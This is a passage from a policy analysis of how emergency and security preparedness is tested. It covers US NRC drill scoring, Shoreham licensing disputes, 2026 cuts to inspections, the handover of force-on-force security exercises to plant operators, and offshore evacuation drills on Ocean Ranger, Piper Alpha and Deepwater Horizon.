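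The 90 per cent threshold has a weak statistical basis. NRC staff reviewed exercise inspection reports from 1994 to 1997, assuming that each exercise had contained ten opportunities and that every opportunity without a recorded problem was a success. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of about 96 per cent. They then took the square root of that percentage, about 9.7, as the standard deviation, subtracted it from the success rate and rounded the result up to 90. The NRC concedes that this "may not be a mathematically rigorous use of the standard deviation".

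For 120 independent opportunities at the historical average success rate, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 percentage points. A plant performing at that average would almost never fall below 90 per cent by chance, so a White score is strong evidence that something is wrong. A Green score is much weaker evidence that all is well, because a plant that failed 8 per cent of its opportunities, more than twice the historical rate, would still score Green in more than 80 per cent of two-year periods.

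The participation indicator exists because the NRC saw that operators could also get a good score by using the same team every year, after "numerous 'dress rehearsals'", since no rule required them to rotate their staff. Participation therefore counts only when the person's performance also counts towards the success rate. A plant can still be Green if a fifth of its key staff have not participated for two years, and some NRC inspectors thought this threshold too generous to be meaningful.

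Real emergencies also count towards the score. In NEI's *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency* (2019), the industry proposed leaving out any declaration that an operator later retracts, because there had been no emergency to classify. The NRC's staff disagreed, calling real declarations "a true test". I think the staff were right, because a shift manager has to decide based on what she knows at the time, and real alarms at unplanned moments are the closest the indicator comes to an unrehearsed sample.

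### Exercises as legal evidence

A court ruling allows opponents of a new plant to use exercise results against it. In 1982 the NRC changed its rules so that its licensing boards, the panels of administrative judges that hear disputes over licences, could reach a decision without considering the results of the emergency exercise. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit struck down the change in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984). The Atomic Energy Act entitles interested parties to a hearing on issues material to a licence. The NRC treated a satisfactory exercise as material, so it could not keep the results out of the hearing.

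The NRC worried that arguments over exercises would delay plants otherwise ready to run, since operators hold the exercise late in the process and any exercise will reveal small mistakes. The court left the NRC free to adopt a standard under which only fundamental defects in the plan would matter.

The best-known test of that standard was at Shoreham, the Long Island plant whose evacuation plans Clarke and Perrow criticised. Suffolk County and New York State believed that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in planning. When the Long Island Lighting Company held its exercise on 13 February 1986, its own employees stood in for county and state officials. The county and the state then used the results to oppose the plant's licence.

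The plan's opponents won two rulings from the licensing judges. In December 1987, a board ruled that the exercise had been too narrow to meet the NRC's requirements. In February 1988, it ruled that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws in the plan, including poor communication when evaluators simulated accidents blocking the evacuation roads. The rulings are consistent because an exercise that leaves out much of the response can still reveal failures in a plan, even though it can't show that the plan works. An appeal board later defined a fundamental flaw as the failure of an essential element of the plan that only a significant revision could remedy.

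The company argued that the county and the state would help in a real accident, whatever they said beforehand. The NRC accepted a version of this argument in a 1987 rule, which presumed that officials who had refused to plan would still do their best in an emergency and generally follow the company's plan. They would plausibly try, but no exercise had tested whether people who had never practised a plan could follow it in an emergency. By the time the NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in 1989, the company had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never ran commercially.

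The ruling covers licensing and gives people who live near an operating plant no right to a hearing after each exercise, so they have to rely on the two agencies' judgement.

### Scenarios that staff can predict

By the 2000s, the simulated accident in many American exercises worsened step by step through the emergency classes and ended in a large release, so experienced staff could guess what was coming. A shift manager who knows roughly when a general emergency will occur can fill in part of the form in advance. Japanese drills before the Fukushima accident were also predictable.

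In 2011 the NRC amended its rules to require operators to vary their exercise scenarios over an eight-year cycle. Each cycle must include an attack on the plant, an accident that starts at or quickly reaches one of the two highest emergency classes, and an event with no release or a release too small to require action by the public. Staff trained on large releases could easily mishandle the last of these, where the right decision may be to leave people where they are.

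The attack scenario tests whether the emergency staff can work with the police, protect employees and make repairs while parts of the site are unsafe. Operators may simulate some of the response in a tabletop exercise because carrying it out would occupy so many people. The scenario is separate from the mock attacks that test a plant's guards.

Varying the scenarios makes the exercises harder to anticipate, but it also means that each type of accident is tested less often. An eight-year cycle contains only four federally evaluated exercises, so federal evaluators may see a plant respond to a simulated fast-moving accident just once in that time. Many of the staff who took part will have left their roles before that type of accident is evaluated again.

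### Judging performance before plans

Some reformers want regulators to spend less time reading plans and more time watching people carry them out. The NRC's 2015 report sets out such a scheme for states and counties. Regulators would examine plans and training only where a state or county had performed inadequately.

The report proposes monthly communications tests and twice-yearly exercises in making protective decisions, at different times of day and sometimes with little or no notice, so that the result doesn't depend on one skilled person on one shift. The exercises would use the real weather. They would involve only emergency centre staff, which would keep costs down and let the scenario change with the wind.

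It also proposes timing the whole chain of decisions. To get people out before the plume arrives, the authorities need

decision time + warning time + evacuation time < time until the release + time for the plume to travel.

Suppose an evacuation takes six hours and the plume needs 15 minutes to reach the nearest homes outside the two-mile ring. If the release comes after eight hours, officials have two and a quarter hours to decide and warn the public. If it comes after one hour, the plume arrives 75 minutes into the emergency. Even an instant decision could not get everyone out by then, so officials would have to tell people to shelter indoors. Meeting a 15-minute deadline is useful in both cases, but it can't make a full evacuation possible in the second.

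The scheme cannot test evacuation, since no county can empty its towns for practice. The report suggests giving credit for real evacuations from hurricanes or wildfires, and tracking population and road congestion elsewhere. These are reasonable substitutes, but the regulator would again be judging inputs for the task that residents care about most.

The report concludes that its scheme would probably need more resources than the existing one. Operators had already shown little enthusiasm for the idea. In 2008, NEI replied that the current approach had worked for years and asked the NRC to finish its other changes first. Existing plants still follow the biennial system.

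The NRC did adopt a performance-based alternative for new designs. Since 2023, 10 CFR 50.160 has let small modular reactors and other new types demonstrate their emergency functions in drills and exercises instead of meeting the detailed planning standards that bind existing plants. Applicants must propose their own performance measures. While the rule was still being prepared, Young (2023) proposed a draft set on behalf of NEI in *Request for NRC Staff Feedback on Proposed Metrics*. The draft counts how many times a plant fails an objective over eight quarters. One failure or none scores Green, and two or more score Yellow.

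This would largely solve the dilution problem. A plant that failed to recommend the right protective action in both of its required demonstrations would turn Yellow, however well it handled its telephone calls. But the incentive to hold more drills would become an incentive to hold fewer. A plant with a 10 per cent chance of failing each demonstration has about a 5 per cent chance of at least two failures in four attempts and about a 61 per cent chance in twenty, so among equally capable plants, the one that practises most in scored drills would tend to look the worst. A Yellow plant could also return to Green at the start of the next quarter by passing one limited drill. The best remedy is probably to decide in advance which demonstrations count and leave the rest for practice.

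The bigger argument over 10 CFR 50.160 is about places where no exercise would happen. The rule lets an applicant base the size of the emergency zone on the dose an accident could deliver. If the zone ends at the site fence, the operator needs no dedicated plan for the surrounding counties, and FEMA has nothing there to evaluate. Supporters say it makes no sense to rehearse an evacuation from a reactor too small to require one. Opponents say that the decision then depends on accident calculations for designs with little operating history, and that emergency planning exists partly in case such calculations are wrong.

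In July 2026 the NRC proposed opening the rule to every reactor, including large ones. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal keeps the requirement for reasonable assurance but allows more flexibility in exercises before a plant starts up. The NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

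### The inspection changes of 2026

The NRC has also cut back its inspections of existing plants. In March 2026 the commissioners approved the plan in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). NRC staff expected the plan to reduce direct inspection hours by 38 per cent, counting some earlier cuts. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* gives the change as a drop from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245.

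The NRC's new inspection procedure, which took effect on 1 July 2026, keeps the exercise held every two years, and inspectors still spend 80 to 85 hours on it. The reductions apply to inspections between exercises. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that inspectors will evaluate drills, changes to emergency plans and the upkeep of emergency preparedness every two years instead of every year. Where a company runs emergency work centrally for several plants, they need to inspect that work only once per period. The NRC's staff also proposed ending the separate procedure for verifying performance indicators and moving its important parts into other inspections.

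Operators and the NRC's staff both argue for the cuts because plants have become safer while the inspection burden has hardly changed. The NRC counted about 60 per cent fewer accident precursors a year than in 2000, and roughly half as many emergency reactor shutdowns a year since 2020 as in the programme's first five years. Verifying the indicators had turned up very few problems, and inspectors said it took more time than its safety value justified. Inspecting the same central team separately at each of a company's plants also seems wasteful.

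The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of 26 January, approved another change, which rewards candour. "White" findings that the operator itself discovers will no longer count in calculating how much extra oversight a plant gets, but inspectors will still follow them up.

The weak point in this case is that accident precursors and reactor shutdowns measure how well staff run a plant, not how well they would respond if it failed. A plant could go twenty years without trouble while its emergency staff got steadily worse. The drill indicator is the closest evidence of emergency response, but it can't establish that staff would respond well. Every indicator that fell below Green between 2015 and 2024 concerned disturbances in the running of a reactor, so no plant dropped below 90 per cent in its drills during that decade. The staff may have been that good, but a plant can stay Green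 while failing every protective action recommendation, and operators grade most of these drills themselves. Independent inspection of ordinary drills is one of the few ways to check whether high scores reflect real ability, and inspectors will now do it half as often.

The 2015 proposal would have cut the reading of plans in exchange for many more tests, whereas the 2026 changes cut the checking of both plans and drills without requiring any extra tests.

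The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memorandum of 25 March in which the commissioners approved the cuts, requires a later assessment of their combined effect and allows the staff to adjust the programme again if safety performance declines significantly. If the NRC relies on the drill indicator to judge emergency response, it could miss a large decline. It would do better to compare inspectors' scores for a random sample of drills with the scores operators gave the same drills, and to restore the yearly inspections if the gap between the two sets of scores grows.

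## Force-on-force tests of nuclear security

In a force-on-force exercise, a nuclear plant's guards face mock attackers who try to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor cool, whereas the accident in an emergency exercise follows a script. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has inspected American nuclear power plants this way since 1991, according to *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) in Nuclear News, the American Nuclear Society's magazine. In April 2026 the agency's commissioners decided that plant operators should run these tests themselves after 2028, while inspectors watch.

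### What counts as an attack, and as a defeat

No guard force can stop every conceivable attacker, so the NRC defines the attack that a plant must be able to repel. This "design basis threat" specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics. Its details are secret, but the general outline is public. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Holt and Andrews, 2012), a report for the US Congress, describes the version that took effect in 2007. The attackers in that version are willing to die and know which equipment to target. They may enter in several teams from different directions, and may combine an assault with a vehicle bomb.

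The threat has a deliberate upper limit. When the NRC strengthened it in 2003, it aimed for the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. The threat excludes attacks from the air, and under a rule dating from 1967 plants need not defend against an enemy state. Critics told the NRC that the definition left out weapons that terrorists use, such as rocket-propelled grenades. In January 2009 the commissioners reportedly split two to two on a staff proposal to give the attackers more capabilities, so the proposal failed. A plant that defeats every mock attack has therefore shown that it can stop attacks up to a certain size, which the public doesn't know.

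The people who play the attackers, called the "mock adversary force", must destroy a "target set" to win. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines this as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or uncover the spent fuel in its cooling pool. Suppose any one of three pumps can keep a reactor cool. The target set is then all three pumps, and attackers who blow up only two have not won.

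### An inspection as the NRC ran it in 2025

Each plant was inspected this way once every three years, and inspectors spent two separate weeks on site. In the first, "planning week", they toured the plant, counted the defenders, noted their positions and studied the written defense strategy. They then tried out attacks in tabletop drills on a model of the plant, and discussed what the police and federal agencies would do. They turned the weak points into attack scenarios with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command.

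The mock adversary force wrote a detailed plan for each scenario. The inspectors approved the plans and passed them to the operator, whose staff drew up the timetable of events and the controllers' instructions.

The exercises took place two weeks later. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the attackers used this time to rehearse, and the operator could challenge any part of a scenario that it considered unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat. That right is reasonable, since defeat by an impossible attack would prove nothing. But it also let the operator bargain over its own test, and the NRC's staff later complained about disputes over scenarios. The agency planned to lengthen the interval to three weeks from 2027, after outside parties asked for a change.

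Some of the operator's employees therefore knew the attack plan well in advance, but the guards were not supposed to. Holt and Andrews report that the guards knew only that an attack would come within a period of several hours. The result depended on the planners keeping the plan secret from their colleagues.

Even without a leak, a few hours' warning of a mock attack removes boredom, one of the main dangers in guarding anything. In 2007 a local television station broadcast recordings of inattentive guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and NRC inspectors confirmed that several guards had been inattentive on several occasions. A mock attack would have been very unlikely to reveal this problem, because guards who expect an attack that evening stay alert.

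During "exercise week", both sides carried weapons that fired only blanks and laser bursts, and wore sensors that registered hits. Controllers simulated explosions and barrier breaches. Afterwards the operator criticised its own performance, and inspectors checked that it had found its mistakes and listed them for correction. If a mock attack exposed a serious gap, the operator had to cover it with temporary measures while it worked out a permanent repair.

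The inspectors then chose one of four verdicts. In the example of the three pumps, the defence was "effective" if the guards stopped the attackers before they reached any pump. It was "marginal" if the attackers destroyed one or two pumps before the guards stopped them, and "ineffective" if they destroyed all three. The verdict was "indeterminate" if a fault in the exercise had skewed the result, or if the guards won by methods that their strategy and training did not include. Withholding an "effective" verdict from an improvised win makes sense in a test of the strategy, because the guards on the next shift might not think of the same method.

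From 2018 to 2025, the defence was ineffective in eight exercises. Each led to a "Green" finding, the lowest of the NRC's four colours, which means very low significance. The NRC can defend this rating on the grounds that nobody had really attacked the plant and that the operator had to correct the weakness. But few people who saw a Green finding on a public list would guess that mock attackers had simulated a meltdown, and they couldn't look it up because the NRC keeps the details of security findings secret.

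### The record of the mock attacks

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of them the attackers managed to simulate a meltdown (Lyman 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*). Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has argued for stricter plant security for more than twenty years. He adds that the owners had strengthened their defences before the tests, so the failure rate on an ordinary day was probably higher.

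The NRC shut the programme down in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent, and several colleagues backed him. After the dissenters went to the press, the agency reinstated the tests but began planning a replacement. The industry proposed that plants run their own mock attacks while the NRC observed. In a second dissent, Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". By Lyman's account, the NRC was about to accept the industry's plan when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made that politically impossible. The NRC suspended the tests for a review and relaunched them in November 2004. In 2005, Congress required a three-year cycle by law.

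The defenders did much better in the new programme. Holt and Andrews count 136 inspections from 2004 to 2010, typically with three mock attacks each. The attackers destroyed a complete target set in ten of those attacks. In 2025 they destroyed one in two of the 33 exercises, and the NRC judged the defence effective in 30 of the others and marginal in one. Two more exercises that year were lost to bad weather, and the NRC cancelled another because Congress had let the agency's funding lapse.

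| Period | Tests | Attackers' successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1998 (Lyman) | 57 plants | 27 plants | 47% of plants |
| 2004–2010 (Holt and Andrews) | 136 inspections, usually with three attacks each | 10 attacks | About 2.5% of attacks; at most 7% of inspections |
| 2025 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | 18 inspections, 33 attacks | 2 attacks | 6% of attacks; at most 11% of inspections |

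The early figure is the share of plants that failed, and a plant that faces three attacks has three chances to fail, so it is most fairly compared with the later rates per inspection. On that basis, the failure rate fell from 47 per cent to 7 per cent or less. The apparent rise since 2010 is based on two attacks in one year, which are too few to establish a trend.

Much of the improvement is probably real. The NRC had made the design basis threat harder in 2003, which should have produced more failures, and Lyman himself says that security has improved significantly since the 1990s. But the industry has supplied the attackers since 2004, whereas the NRC supplied them in the old programme. Some of the drop in failures could therefore come from weaker attackers, and the two explanations cannot be separated using the published figures.

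Lyman puts the current failure rate at five to ten per cent of the plants tested each year. Eight ineffective exercises in eight years, at roughly 18 inspections a year, would be a rate of between five and six per cent, at the low end of his range. In two of the eight years, no plant failed.

Mock attacks reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily find in security plans. The NRC's staff wrote in February 2026 that these weaknesses had become rarer. But inspectors still find them at plants that have already been through several inspections and exercises, so there is good reason to keep testing plants that have passed before.

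### Who plays the attackers

The law that requires the exercises also requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results, as far as the agency considers "necessary and appropriate". The NRC lists three safeguards: an independent mock adversary force, standard laser equipment that the NRC provides, and scenarios that the NRC develops with little input from the operator.

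The first of these is the weakest, because the attackers come from the industry they test. NEI, the industry's trade association, manages one of the two teams, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. In 2019 the commissioners agreed to accept more industry-managed teams, and an operator may set up its own if the NRC's staff approve. When the programme began, the attackers were security officers drawn from many plants. An officer who attacks another plant may later have to defend his own against colleagues who remember how hard he tried, which may give him a reason to hold back.

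The industry first chose Wackenhut to manage the mock attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at many nuclear plants, so the same company could be managing both sides of an exercise. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned the attack team's independence and noted that the Department of Energy had accused Wackenhut of cheating in earlier exercises.

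Several rules limit the conflict of interest. Officers may not attack their home plant, and NRC inspectors and special forces advisers watch how the attack team prepares. In 2010 the NRC reported that the teams were credible and well trained. The inspectors and advisers would probably notice a lazy or incompetent attacker, but they are less likely to notice a skilled one who chooses the second-best route, because they would have to know the plant as well as he does.

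Laser equipment is used to register who has been shot. If the guards' sensors fail to register hits, guards can keep fighting after being shot, which makes them much harder to defeat. The NRC borrows its equipment from the Department of Energy, which sets the standard for testing and calibrating it. The NRC once considered letting operators use their own equipment but found that it varied too much in safety and capability. NEI also preferred using the NRC's equipment to developing its own standard.

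Control over the scenario does the most to offset the weakness of the first safeguard. Mock attackers from a company friendly to the operator can still test the defences hard if a government inspector has told them to attack the door that worries the operator most.

Operators also run their own mock attacks every year, and NRC inspectors observe some of them. None of the three safeguards applies to those exercises.

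### What the staff proposed and what the Commission approved

In 2014 the NRC cut the number of force-on-force exercises it leads at each inspection from three to two, and began observing an operator-run exercise. On 1 January 2026 it cut the number to one, and began observing one operator-run exercise more thoroughly in each three-year cycle.

A month later, in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC staff asked to reverse part of this. They wanted to go back to two NRC-led exercises during one visit and stop observing the operator's own exercises. They argued that a single exercise may end quickly, or test only a narrow line of attack and leave most of the guards with nothing to do. A second exercise also gives inspectors another chance if bad weather or a technical fault spoils the first.

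The commissioners replied in a memorandum dated 2 April, although the agency's public account dates the vote to 3 April. They approved much of the staff's paper but rejected the second exercise, and they added a step the staff had not proposed.

| | Staff proposal, February 2026 | Commission's decision for 2026–2028 | Commission's decision for later cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-led exercises per inspection | Two | One | None |
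| Observation of operator-run exercises | End it | Keep it, and find cheaper ways of doing it | One observed exercise replaces the NRC-led one |
| Description of outcomes | Drop "effective" and "ineffective"; a defeat is no longer a finding in itself | Make outcomes "about learning and correcting any weaknesses" | Not specified |
| Scenario | Operator may write it from the NRC's choices; NRC approves it | Operators may take a larger role | Details left to a transition plan |
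| Attackers and laser equipment | Keep the current arrangements | No change | Move away from those the NRC provides |

The NRC memorandum approves a new way of describing outcomes but doesn't mention the labels "effective" and "ineffective". Nuclear News reports that the agency will remove both, along with "indeterminate". Under the staff's proposal, a plant no longer receives a finding just because its guards lose. The operator still has to correct the weakness, and inspectors still follow up and can issue findings for other failings they discover.

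Under the approved arrangement for scenarios, the NRC chooses the target set, the direction of the attack and the features of the design basis threat that the attackers may use. Operators may then choose to write the scenario, the attackers' detailed plan and the controllers' instructions, subject to the NRC's approval. The NRC staff expected most operators, and perhaps all, to do so.

The staff also announced two changes that didn't need a vote. First, the industry is developing a scoring system, similar to one the Department of Energy uses, that caps how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario may combine. Second, live tests will no longer include certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through "unattended openings", which are narrow passages that cross the security boundary. The staff made this change because such attacks had often produced indeterminate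 results. Inspectors will assess these tactics on other visits instead. But a narrow opening that nobody watches is an obvious place for a real attacker to try, and inspectors will now have to judge it without seeing anyone use it.

### The case for operator-run tests

The NRC's staff say the verdicts had created a "win or lose" mentality. An operator that could receive a finding had a strong reason to argue about the scenario beforehand and the exercise's artificial conditions afterwards, instead of learning from the result. Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that without the verdicts both sides would concentrate on what they could gain from the exercise. He also expected more realistic scenarios, because operators know their plants better than the NRC does.

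The proposal copies the approach used for emergency exercises, in which the operator writes the scenario and inspectors judge mainly whether the operator can find its own mistakes. This approach only partly suits mock attacks, because whoever writes the scenario decides how clever the enemy is. In an accident scenario, physics limits how mild the events can be.

The other reason was to save resources. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the revised security inspections will use about half the previous resources, and cites a May 2025 executive order directing the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. The staff estimated that the old mock-attack inspection, held every three years, took 393 hours of inspectors' time. Their two-exercise version would take 208 hours if the NRC wrote the scenarios and 144 if the operator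 did.

The NRC staff estimate that cutting the second exercise would save only about 32 more hours every three years, or one day for a team of four. The NRC would lose a good deal of information. If a plant's guards would lose one attack in five, a single exercise has a 20 per cent chance of revealing this weakness, compared with 36 per cent for two independent exercises. The operator would save more than the NRC because it has to field a second guard force for each exercise, but saving inspectors' time is a weak reason to cut the exercise.

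NEI had asked for more than the staff proposed. In July 2025 it recommended that the NRC stop leading mock attacks at operating plants, let operators lead them, and focus on "credible threats and tactics". In September it offered a fallback in which the NRC would set the main features of each scenario and keep the final say, while operators wrote the details. Industry representatives welcomed the end of "pass/fail" outcomes as more constructive oversight, and some described a return to two NRC-led exercises as a step backwards. The staff's proposal on scenarios closely resembles NEI's fallback. The commissioners adopted that proposal for the current cycle, but from the next cycle they gave the industry most of what NEI had recommended in July.

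### Lyman's objection

Three days after the vote, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. He called them a "stage-managed event", in which plant managers would run everything and the NRC could only watch. In his view, the conflict of interest violates the law Congress passed in 2005.

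Groom answers that the NRC would never release all control to operators and will still choose the target. If the NRC does keep that choice after the handover, an important part of the third safeguard would remain. The first two are in more doubt, because the Commission discusses in its memorandum moving away from the attackers and laser equipment that the NRC now provides. The Commission also directs its staff to identify any "unintended consequences" of doing so.

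Lyman's legal argument is plausible but not decisive. Under the law, the Commission "shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises. This could mean that the NRC must run the exercises, or only that it must evaluate them. The law also lets the Commission decide how much protection against conflicts of interest is necessary. The NRC's lawyers did not object to the staff's paper, but that paper did not contain the operator-run programme, which, as Lyman rightly says, the staff never offered as an option. The staff had proposed to stop observing operator-run exercises altogether.

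The staff foresaw some of the criticism. The drawbacks they listed for their own, milder proposal included uneven quality in the scenarios that operators write, and perceptions that oversight had become less direct and that operators were less accountable for correcting their weaknesses.

Others had worried about self-inspection before the decision. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, a March CNN report on the NRC's wider inspection cuts (Nilsen, 2026), Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the agency, pointed to Japan, where "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima accident. An NRC employee told CNN that federal inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. Neither was speaking about mock attacks in particular, but a plant that overlooks safety problems could also overlook weaknesses in its security.

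The strongest objection to the decision, and a simpler one than Lyman's, may be that the NRC could abolish the penalty and still record whether the attackers destroyed the target set. Its reason for dropping the verdicts is that they led to penalties and quarrels. According to the staff's paper, the annual report to Congress will have to change because the NRC will no longer determine formal outcomes. If so, the yearly count of ineffective exercises will end just as operators take over the tests, and nobody outside the agency could tell whether the failure rate had changed. The Commission has told its staff to act promptly if they see a significant decline in performance, and a count of defeats is one of the most direct ways to detect one.

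### Developments since April 2026

In June the NRC proposed a wider rewrite of its security rules. The proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would replace many detailed physical security requirements with performance standards and loosen other rules, such as those on drug testing. The agency estimates net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of them for the industry. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC press release that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The public had until 27 July to comment.

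The NRC says the proposed rule would give operators more flexibility while maintaining protection against credible threats. A regulator that stops prescribing how to build a defence needs another way to check whether it works, and a mock attack is the most direct. The rule would therefore make good force-on-force exercises more valuable, but the NRC is preparing to stop running them.

In a September 2026 essay, Lyman says that the proposed rule would change the definition of radiological sabotage so that a meltdown deliberately caused by terrorists, even one as severe as Three Mile Island in 1979, would not count if projected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. If he is right, and if the NRC used the new definition in mock attacks, the attackers could cause a simulated meltdown and still be judged to have lost the exercise.

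The NRC's staff have until June 2028 to tell the commissioners how the handover will work. They are to base the plan on experience from the current cycle, in which each plant should go through one NRC-led exercise and one that it runs itself. The staff can compare the results of the two only if inspectors record who won. If guards at the same plants win noticeably more often when their employer supplies the attackers, the commissioners would have good reason to reconsider the handover.

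## Offshore musters, evacuation drills and lifeboat launches

If fire breaks out on an offshore rig and no helicopter can land, the people on board have to gather at a lifeboat that may hang 15 metres above the sea, climb in, lower it and drive it clear. Crews practise parts of this every week or every month, far more often than a nuclear plant holds its federally evaluated exercise. But launching a lifeboat is dangerous even in calm weather, and seafarers have died practising it.

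### What a routine drill covers

An evacuation begins with an alarm and a muster, in which everyone reports to an assigned place to be counted. Drills usually cover these steps better than the later ones.

| Step | What a routine drill usually includes | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Someone sounds it at an agreed time | Deciding whether the readings justify sounding it |
| Muster | People walk to their stations and put on lifejackets | Smoke, darkness, blocked corridors |
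| Head count | One person ticks names off a list | Missing, injured or terrified people |
| Decision to abandon | The scenario supplies it | Poor information, or a leader who is dead or overwhelmed |
| Boarding | A few crew members climb in | A full boat, stretchers |
| Launch | The crew lowers a lightly loaded boat in good weather | A full load, heavy seas, a tilting deck |
| Getting clear | The crew starts the engine and steers | Fire, debris, waves that push the boat back |
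| Recovery | The crew hoists the boat back into place | Getting survivors out of the boat or the sea |

In a drill, recovery means winching the lifeboat back up to its deck, which isn't part of a real evacuation, where a ship or helicopter picks up the survivors. Hoisting a boat with people in it is one of the most dangerous parts of a drill, so some of the drill's risk comes from a step that gives no practice at evacuating.

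### Ocean Ranger and Piper Alpha

The Ocean Ranger was drilling off Newfoundland when it got into trouble in a severe storm in February 1982. According to Lloyd's Market Association (2025), an insurance industry body, the crew radioed ashore at about 1:00 on 15 February that the rig was listing, and at 1:30 that the list had passed 15 degrees and they were going to their lifeboat stations. The rig sank at about 3:15, according to Patterson's paper on offshore training. Some of the 84 people aboard got off the rig, but rescuers could not save any of them.

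Patterson, drawing on the Canadian Royal Commission that investigated the disaster, attributes the losses to design flaws, inadequate training and a lack of suitable evacuation and survival equipment. No one survived, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But a good drill record would have proved little about how the crew would fare that night. The rig carried more than enough lifejackets but no survival suits, so a crew that put on its lifejackets perfectly every week would still have had almost no protection from the North Atlantic in winter. The lifeboats' hooks opened only when the sea had taken the boat's weight, which is easy in a flat calm but much harder when waves keep lifting and dropping the boat.

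The Ocean Ranger commission made 136 recommendations, according to *Ocean Ranger Inquiry*, a page by C-NLOPB, the regulator of Newfoundland's offshore industry. Emergency training became mandatory as a result, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Response to the Ocean Ranger Disaster*.

Following the drill may have cost lives on Piper Alpha, a production platform in the British North Sea. An explosion at about 22:00 on 6 July 1988 started an oil fire, and thick black smoke engulfed most of the platform within seconds. Smoke and fire trapped many of the 226 people aboard in the accommodation block and cut them off from the survival craft (Sylvester-Evans, 1990, *Background*). Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* reports that most of the men waited there, as their drills had taught them, until the block fell into the sea. The disaster killed 165 of those aboard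 and two rescuers, according to AIChE's *Piper Alpha Case History*, a summary of the official inquiry. Survivors escaped by jumping or climbing down to the sea (Los Angeles Times, 1990, *British Report Faults Oxy for ’88 Rig Blast*).

The drill made sense for most offshore emergencies, when people need a sheltered place to wait for a helicopter or an order. But it depended on the shelter staying habitable and on somebody giving the order. Flight Safety Australia quotes the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who surmised that the platform's manager probably knew the lifeboats were out of reach, and that this may have added to his panic and his inability to give orders. A muster drill can't reveal either weakness if the manager is always present and the air is always clear. It can even make things worse by strengthening the habit of waiting.

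Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. Britain's energy secretary told the House of Commons that Cullen had found neither workers nor managers adequately trained or prepared for a major emergency (Hansard, 1990). Besides better training, Cullen wanted each operator to submit a "safety case", a formal demonstration that it controlled its major hazards and had provided a temporary refuge and a means of full evacuation (Hansard, 1991). Engineers can calculate how long a refuge will keep out smoke, which musters cannot show.

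They still have to predict how people will behave. At a conference on the disaster, under the heading "People do not behave like ball-bearings", Fitzgerald (1990) asked whether people would use evacuation equipment well enough to reach the rate its designers had assumed.

### Deepwater Horizon

Much better evidence about drills is available from the Deepwater Horizon, because most of its crew lived to testify and investigators had its training records. The rig, owned by Transocean, was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out on the evening of 20 April 2010. Eleven people died and 115 escaped. The US Coast Guard (2011) examined the evacuation in its part of the joint federal investigation.

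The crew held fire drills every Sunday at 10:30. Outside contractors and drilling staff with systems to monitor did not have to attend. One officer testified that the crew never held a drill that combined well control with abandoning the rig, although the company listed a blowout as a major hazard. In the record of the last drill, two days before the disaster, an observer noted that the fire team was reluctant to wear protective hoods because they were hot, and the rig's manager added that the crew should treat drills as "the real deal".

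Under the rig's procedures, the officer on watch should have sounded the general alarm once two gas detectors had gone off. Several went off and the bridge crew acknowledged them, but nobody sounded the general alarm until after the explosions at about 21:50. The officer later said, "It was a lot to take in."

People then made their way to the boats in the dark, over decks slippery with drilling mud. Those heading for one indoor muster point found that it had collapsed. At one lifeboat, people were too frightened to count off accurately, so the organisers gave up the count and filled the boat. Nobody completed a full head count until the survivors were aboard a nearby supply ship, more than an hour later.

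The rig's master was supposed to command one lifeboat and the chief mate the other, but the emergency plan also gave them duties on the bridge and with the fire team, and neither left in his lifeboat. One boat's coxswain seemed to be waiting for orders until a visiting Transocean manager told him to go. The manager then held the second boat for the master, who arrived and said he was going to the liferafts instead. A desk review might have caught this clash of duties, but a drill would have revealed it only if it had combined a fire with an evacuation, as happened that night.

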